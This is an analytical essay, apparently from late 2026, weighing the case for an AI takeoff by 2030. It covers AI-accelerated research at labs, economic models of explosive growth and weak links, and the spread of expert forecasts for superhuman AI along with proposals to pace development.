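Google's result makes METR's finding harder to generalize. If good coding agents were enough to double a company's rate of progress, Google should have noticed at least some acceleration. Anthropic may have better agents or use them more effectively. It may also have had more catching up to do, as nostalgebraist suggests.

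A measure that does not depend on benchmarks would help. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are useful in themselves, and no company can train a model to score well on a count of them. But their rate is still an indirect guide to the pace of AI research. It could rise because more people are looking for software flaws, for example, and an AI that finds many flaws may be little help in training its successor.

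### What well-specified tasks leave out

METR's conclusion applies to tasks for which success can be defined in advance. Models also now score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's tests. Those tests can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one, so estimates of recent progress depend increasingly on the few hard tests that remain.

Benchmark scores can also overstate how much useful work AI can do. SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on real software problems. In March 2026 METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests. If the share that maintainers would accept rises more slowly than the share that passes, the benchmark will exaggerate progress.

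A more specific reason to expect the index to rise faster than general ability is that companies can train a model directly on tasks a computer can grade, and AI agents can search for training methods that raise the score. Both are much harder for research judgment, which was still weak in the models *TASTE* tested. AI could double the pace of progress on gradable tasks while research judgment improved slowly or not at all.

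How much this matters for a takeoff depends partly on whether Dwarkesh Patel is right that AI research is mostly a search for methods that improve a number. If he is, AECI may capture most of the abilities the loop needs. METR's interviews suggest that in October AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

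## Whether fast AI progress would transform the economy by 2030

The fourth premise of a takeoff by 2030 is that its effects spread beyond the AI companies. If they spread slowly, AI could become superhuman by 2030 while the economy grew only a little faster than usual. Based on the economic evidence, that combination is more likely than explosive economic growth by then.

### What counts as explosive growth

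Economists who study explosive growth usually define it as output rising by 30 percent a year or more. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) apply the term to any year in which inflation-adjusted world output is more than 30 percent above its previous peak, so a rapid recovery from a disaster does not count.

American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years and is 22 percent larger after ten years. At 30 percent, it doubles in less than three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten.

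Computers did not change the long-run rate of economic growth. According to Jones, an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who had known this in 1970 would have predicted another half-century of 2 percent growth.

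### Why AI workers could make growth explode

The case for explosive growth is that AI could let labor accumulate through investment, as machines already do. A country can invest part of its output in more machines, but it cannot buy a larger population. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less because there are too few people to work with it. If AI could do people's jobs, companies could get more labor by buying more chips.

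Let K be everything that investment can produce, including AI workers, and let A be the level of technology. Output is

Y = A × K^c

If c is 1, doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output. A larger economy can also afford more research, which raises A. Here r is the returns to research for the whole economy rather than for AI software. Growth accelerates if

c + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the American economy, so growth would accelerate with any c above 0.68. An r that low would make a software-only loop fade, but growth in the wider economy could still accelerate because extra output pays for more AI workers and machines as well as more research.

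They also calculate that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any technological progress, if AI workers were cheap enough. They put the cost of an AI system able to do one person's work at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow explosively.

The estimate of how much computation the brain performs is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and if that continued, it would offset most of the difference by 2030. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which many jobs would need.

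This is a strong argument about what would happen once AI could replace people in nearly all work, but it provides much less information about when that would happen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century.

### Weak links

Most products depend on many tasks, and doing more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Suppose an economy has 100 workers split evenly across ten tasks, and every product needs one unit of each task. AI then makes nine of the tasks free. If the 90 displaced workers all move to the tenth task, it has 100 workers instead of ten, and output rises tenfold.

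Output cannot rise further until people get better at the tenth task or AI learns to do it, even if AI becomes a million times better at the other nine. The tenth task used to account for a tenth of costs and now accounts for all of them. Moving the 90 people to the tenth task also takes time. If only ten of them have switched by 2030, output merely doubles, and if none have, it does not rise.

Real tasks can replace each other to some extent. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and s is the share of costs that went to the tasks AI now does for nothing, output rises by a factor of

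[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

This formula comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and holds for σ below 1. It assumes that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's version assumes that everyone moves, which multiplies the gain by another 1 / (1 − s).

| σ | A third of costs automated, nobody moves | Nine-tenths automated, nobody moves | Nine-tenths automated, everyone moves |
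|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No gain | No gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They treat cognitive work as a third of the economy and calculate that making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by only 18 percent. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent even with σ at 0.5.

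The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic because they are based on an unlimited supply of AI labor. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labor force. The small numbers may be too low for the long run, since people eventually change jobs, but for 2030 the assumption that few people will do so is probably more accurate.

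Even a tenfold gain produces explosive growth only if it comes quickly. Spread over eight years, it would mean growth of about 33 percent a year, compared with about 8 percent if spread over thirty.

### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which make further automation possible. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In a much faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 in this version, unless some essential tasks always need people.

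Whether such tasks exist matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti suggest as examples running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5 percent of tasks were never automated, automating the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent.

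The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

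Economists and AI optimists disagree more deeply about whether past automation is a good guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. That criticism of Jones is fair, since neither simulation includes an AI that learns to do nearly all cognitive work within a few years. But such an AI would still leave the physical tasks, and the forecast's date is ten years after 2030.

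### The speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. A company may release a better model every few months, but a hospital has to test any product built on it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

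Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electric power.

AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because a very capable AI could help redesign the workplace by planning the changes and writing the software for them. New companies could also use AI workers from the start, without having to convert an old organisation. These are good reasons to doubt that adoption must take forty years, but weaker reasons to expect it to take only two. Even a very capable AI would not remove the need for clinical trials or building permits, and people may not trust it with dangerous work until it has a long track record.

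Governments could add to the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth permanently, because the rewards for allowing it would be so large. They point out that England restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep its industrial technology from spreading. Smuggling defeated the policy, and England gave it up in the 1840s after about sixty years. A five-year delay would make little difference to a forecast for this century, but it would rule out explosive growth by 2030.

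*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes like this one are mostly about how technological change happens, not about the technology. Two people could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2029 and still disagree by decades about when it will transform the economy.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues model capability and adoption separately. They estimate the share of tasks in the American economy that AI could affect, then multiply it by how often people use AI for those tasks. In their extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030 and people use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time, so it changes 30 percent of the work.

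| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI changes | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
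| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth in the extreme scenario is about half the rate economists call explosive. The American economy grew faster than the extreme scenario's rate from 1941 to 1943, during the Second World War, but has grown far more slowly in recent decades. The substantial scenario's 5.4 percent growth would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s internet boom. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, and the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario.

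The scenarios have no probabilities, and 15.4 percent is not an upper limit. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it could not produce a singularity whatever the inputs. Korinek and colleagues say the model probably underestimates how much AI speeds up innovation.

Still, the extreme scenario shows why smarter AI alone might not add much more by 2030. Cognitive workers do roughly 60 percent of the tasks in the model, and AI can already affect most of these, or 50 percent of all tasks. A superintelligence could raise that share to about 60 percent and make each use more productive. But if people still used it only 60 percent of the time, much of the economy would work as before.

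In late 2025, only 18 percent of American firms used AI. Those firms use it for just some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI about 10 percent of the time on tasks where it could help. Reaching 60 percent by 2030 would require a sixfold increase in less than four years.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, proposed a way to check whether an economic singularity is approaching. He meant a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. In a 2021 paper he looked for six signs:

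- Capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labor.
- Productivity growth is speeding up.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The stock of capital is growing faster than output.
- Computers and software make up more of that stock.
- More of the gain in productivity is missing from official statistics.

Nordhaus concluded in a paper that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing, and according to a forum summary of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, capital's share of income was rising so slowly that it would take about a century to approach 100 percent. One commenter on the forum objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular view of technological change.

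Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs and adds nine others. It drops the ratio of capital to output because that could move either way. The ratio might rise if companies build a lot of computing capacity before it produces much, but in a fully automated economy it would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

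On July 1, 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated six indicators neutral, including output growth and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence, including interest rates, which should rise if investors expect to be much richer soon. Only two gave strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research.

The lab bases those two ratings on a comparison of each indicator with simulations in which its earlier trend stops in 2010. An indicator can therefore score as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before 2010, and the lab describes both indicators as continuing their historical trends.

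### Output and jobs in late 2026

American productivity then had its best quarter since 2020. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, with output up and hours unchanged. But quarterly figures vary widely, and the bureau had first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, and in manufacturing it fell.

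Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth AI has caused. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that companies had finished the costly work of preparing for AI and were starting to benefit. A month later, an Economist article, which The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, pointed to investment instead. Jason Furman of Harvard attributed about 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related investment, which adds to output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found almost no underlying productivity gain once they excluded the effect of such investment.

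Hiring was weak, with employers adding an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and cutting jobs in November (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Rising productivity could explain why output grew so much faster than employment, but AI need not be the cause. According to the Economist article, tighter immigration policy had slowed the growth of the labor force and removed many workers from less productive industries, which raises average productivity.

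Labor's share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The weak-links models predict such a fall in the early stages of automation, but tariffs also affect the figure. Haver Analytics points out that the official measure counts taxes such as customs duties as part of output, though neither workers nor owners receive them. After removing those taxes, it found no sign of an AI-driven fall up to the first quarter of 2026.

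None of this rules out a boom in 2029. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so an economy heading for the extreme scenario would look fairly ordinary in 2026. But the schedule is demanding, because annual growth would have to increase more than twelvefold in about three years to get from 2.4 percent to 30 percent by 2030.

### Which kinds of singularity could still arrive by 2030

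Slow adoption weakens the forecast of an intelligence explosion the least, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. A company could reach superintelligence in 2029 while most businesses were still deciding how to use models from 2027.

Vinge's singularity, in which people can no longer foresee what comes next, could also arrive by 2030 with economic growth still at 3 percent. Weak links limit the benefits of AI, but Jones warns that they may make its risks arrive sooner, since breaking one link can disrupt everything that depends on it. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software to attack the financial system long before AI has automated most jobs.

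Nordhaus's economic singularity is much less likely by 2030 than superintelligence is. It would require AI to take over physical as well as cognitive work, and businesses and governments around the world to adopt it within a few years. Evidence of fast progress inside AI companies therefore does little to support a forecast of explosive growth by 2030.

Slow adoption could still delay the intelligence explosion itself if weak sales made lenders stop financing new data centres before AI could do all AI research.

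## The dates forecasters give

The last premise in the case for a takeoff by 2030 is about timing. In 2026, forecasts for AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all mental work ranged from 2027 to about 2050. Some of that range comes from disagreement about how AI will develop, but much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions at different times.

### Forecasts made in 2026

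The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed of the short-timeline forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead share a model but choose their own inputs, so their dates differ. On November 10, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent.

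Three days after the AI Futures Project's forecast, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave him an even more urgent forecast in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview released on November 16.

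Two founders of Google DeepMind also gave early dates for AGI. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. On November 25, according to the news site Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, was much more doubtful in a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

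The most distant dates come from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from the spring.

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear |
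| Lifland | April 2 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo | August 16 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 (80% range January 2027 to April 2030) | As fast as technically feasible |
| Halstead | August 16 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | As fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland | August 16 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | As fast as technically feasible |
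| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 13 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano | November 16 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |
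| Mowshowitz | November 18 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |
| Hassabis | October | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | None stated |
| Legg | November 25 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | None stated |
| Erdil | November 27 | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | November 27 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
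| Panel: experts | April 20 – May 11 | AGI | Median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Panel: superforecasters | April 20 – May 11 | AGI | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The median date under that assumption is 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, half of 80, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

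Prediction platforms are a less useful guide. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, cover few questions of general interest and settle them by criteria that are easy to game. A platform's date for AGI is when its users expect AI to pass the test specified in the question, which may be very different from a takeoff.

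### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project first pushed its forecasts later, then moved them earlier. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because the new model assumed less help from AI in the years before that point.

At that stage the date depended on METR's time horizon. A forecaster guessed the length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage, and the model extended the trend to that length. In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required, at 80 percent success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, this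 change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

By August the group had lost some faith in the time horizon. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to set the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that

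months until an Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Here U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 for D. With those values, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the guesses for uplift and doubling time. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April, and the group worked out a doubling time of about 3.5 months from their reports. Those numbers give mid-2027. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial with programmers, gives May 2029 if the doubling time stays at five months. Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 with a doubling time of ten months gives early 2030.

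The full model also lets AI speed up its own development. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so they were hardly independent. His colleagues made larger allowances for error. Lifland moved the date later because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

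After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that if Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace and AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. The group quickly tried several methods of estimating when SAR would arrive.

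| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of improvement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of their own speed-up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Growth in the speed-up that each point of capability adds | July or December 2027 |
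| Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | Runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the full model. It assumes AI progress continues at its recent, faster pace without accelerating further, and estimates when AI would choose experiments well enough for a company to do without people. The labor uplift and automation methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which tends to make their dates later. Staff reports are probably too high, which tends to make the dates earlier.

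Davidson's model adds little independent support because it assumes that a software-only singularity happens. On that assumption, it forecasts superintelligence in about a year, and the group infers that SAR must come somewhat earlier. Someone who doubts that the loop can sustain itself has no reason to accept the assumption.

Filtering instead runs the full model many times, each time with different values for its uncertain inputs. The group discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. In a typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September, so SAR was close. When the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

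Filtering is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. Here the evidence was very unlikely under the model, which suggests that the model itself may be wrong. If it is, the few runs that match the evidence could do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model failed but reached no strong conclusion, so the February date deserves less weight than the others.

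The November forecasts depend mostly on two inputs, one of which is METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up by a factor of 1.3, and if AI caused 80 percent of that, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24. That is only slightly more than the 1.2 the group tried for May, so most of the reason for the revision would disappear.

The other is research taste, for which the evidence conflicts. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions with checkable outcomes. But the same model scored near chance on *TASTE*, which tests judgments about whole research proposals. The forecasters' inputs for how fast AI's taste improves already ranged from 2.3 (Lifland) to 3 (Kokotajlo). In a straight-line extrapolation, that difference alone would turn a ten-month wait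 into a thirteen-month one.

The methods also draw largely on data from one company, Anthropic, including its staff polls, its automation levels and the capability scores behind METR's estimate. A flaw in that data could shift most of the dates together.

### Why some forecasts are for 2027 and others for 2050

Part of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. A SAR only has to do AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panelists must also agree that the system exists. An AI that had secretly taken over a company's research would not count.

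Definitions explain much less of the gap between the panel and the forecast for TED-AI. TED-AI has to beat top experts, which is a harder test of ability than beating a 90th-percentile professional. Commercial release, lower costs and slow agreement among panelists might add a few years, but not plausibly twenty.

Some of the remaining gap comes from when people answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) followed forecasters who had published more than one date. Only Benjamin Todd moved his forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The panel's survey closed on May 11, months before METR's report from inside Anthropic. The panel's experts expected the longest task that AI could do with 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3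 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

A new survey would probably produce earlier dates, but the panel tends to change its forecasts slowly. The institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and they still gave only an 11 percent chance to 10, the level closest to a singularity. Moving their median for AGI from 2050 to the late 2020s would take a far larger change in their views.

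The forecasters' backgrounds also matter. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of its superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. Their proven skill on geopolitical questions may not carry over to a technology without precedent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters' recent predictions of AI progress had been too slow and company leaders' slightly too fast.

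Employees of AI companies see models before the public does, but they have money and reputations at stake. In October, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares the views of its staff with those of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. The staff may expect faster progress because they know about unreleased work, or because people who expect little from AI seldom go to work for Anthropic. A Nobel-level discovery is a weaker milestone than a takeoff, since an AI could make one while people still ran AI research.

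The remaining disagreement is about the feedback loop. The conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo isolates it well because both are specialists, spoke on the same day, and had seen the same public evidence. Patel asked each of them about extreme superintelligence within a few years. Erdil thought the evidence justified only a 10 to 20 percent probability of a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips and data, in the next three years. Kokotajlo thought the probability was above 50 percent.

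These probabilities are closer together than the two men's dates suggest. Full automation comes within a few years if the loop works, but might take until the 2040s if progress has to wait for more chips and data. A person who gives the loop a 55 percent chance therefore has a median in the 2020s, while a person who gives it 20 percent has one around 2040. Very little probability falls between those dates, so a modest change of opinion can move a median by more than a decade, which helps explain the sudden revisions in November.

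Better measurements may not settle the matter, because people who accept the same measurement of AI's research ability still disagree about how much acceleration it implies. METR (2025) therefore ran a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical situations.

### The condition that nobody slows down

Many of the shortest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately holds AI back. Alexander illustrates the difference between ordinary and conditional forecasts with an election. An ordinary question is whether a party will win, and a conditional one is what a win would do to the chance of a stock market crash. The November forecast for SAR is conditional in the same way, and to turn it into a forecast of what will happen, one has to add the chance of a slowdown:

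P(SAR in 2027) = P(SAR | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(SAR | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose the chance of SAR in 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall chance is then 45 percent, so a forecaster can consistently say that SAR in 2027 is likely without a slowdown but unlikely overall.

The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August. Its documentation implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Lifland and colleagues then chose to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative. Such a forecast is more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but readers who take it for a prediction of what will actually happen will think the group expects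 governments and companies to do nothing to slow it.

In his interview with Patel, Christiano gave both an overall forecast and a conditional one. He put the risk of an AI takeover during the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and said it would be significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed, so he evidently thinks they might not.

In 2026, people proposed several ways to slow AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI research. Such tools would not change any date until someone used them. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #197* as a five-part vision for legislation. Amodei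 suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A wait of that length would slow a takeoff much more than it would slow gradual development. If each generation of models takes six months, two or three extra months make it a third to a half longer. If AI has shortened preparation so much that a generation takes only a little over three months, nearly all of it training, the same wait would raise that to between five and slightly over six months, cancelling most of the time automation had saved. The effect would be smaller if researchers could do other useful work in the meantime. Two such waits before SAR would move its forecast date from late 2027 to the first half of 2028, still well before 2030.

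Christiano's own proposal would have a greater effect. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he proposes that companies pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress, as Cotra assumed, growth in computing power alone would sustain a third to half of the old pace, so a gain that used to take one year would take two or three. However, the chips bought during the pause could make a later takeoff faster.

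Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They and Christiano publish early dates partly to persuade people to act. If they succeed, SAR will not arrive in 2027, and their conditional forecast will remain untested.

### Objections to the November revisions

The most detailed reply is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), by an economist who had at first largely accepted METR's findings. Tadepalli argues that faster progress at Anthropic is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. METR did not study that step, which is where people with long timelines often expect the delay, because AI would need data from fields where it can't easily check its own work.

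This is a strong objection to the 35 to 65 percent forecast for TED-AI, though it doesn't affect the forecast for SAR. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is a later stage of the same progression, so any evidence that SAR will arrive sooner is also evidence that TED-AI will. Mowshowitz accepts the link, since he expects a company with a SAR to build a TED-AI quickly.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to experiment with, so computing power for experiments has probably grown faster than before. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling this computing power relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

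If so, the filtered simulation is affected most, because it takes AI's contribution as its starting point. The research taste extrapolation is less affected because it relies only on the recent pace, whatever caused it. But that pace may not last, since a company can't keep moving chips from other uses into experiments forever.

On staff reports, Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models, a trade few of its researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of the team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts those answers into a labor uplift of about 1.3 times, which would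 make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The answers measure what researchers had gained since GPT-5.2, which was itself a capable coding model, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, though not by much. Even so, the gain seems unlikely to reach seven. Multiplied together, the effects of the extra computing power and the survey's uplift make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is well below METR's central estimate of 2, but above the 1.3 that METR would not have found surprising.

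Google's recovery is another reason to doubt that AI assistance already decides which company leads. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a rival to OpenAI and Anthropic because they expected better internal models to keep those two ahead. By late November, Google's newest Gemini models were scoring very well on public benchmarks, even though its own report had found no significant acceleration from AI. If AI assistance were already decisive, Google should have fallen further behind, since it gained less from it. Tadepalli acknowledges that Google may still trail in internal models.

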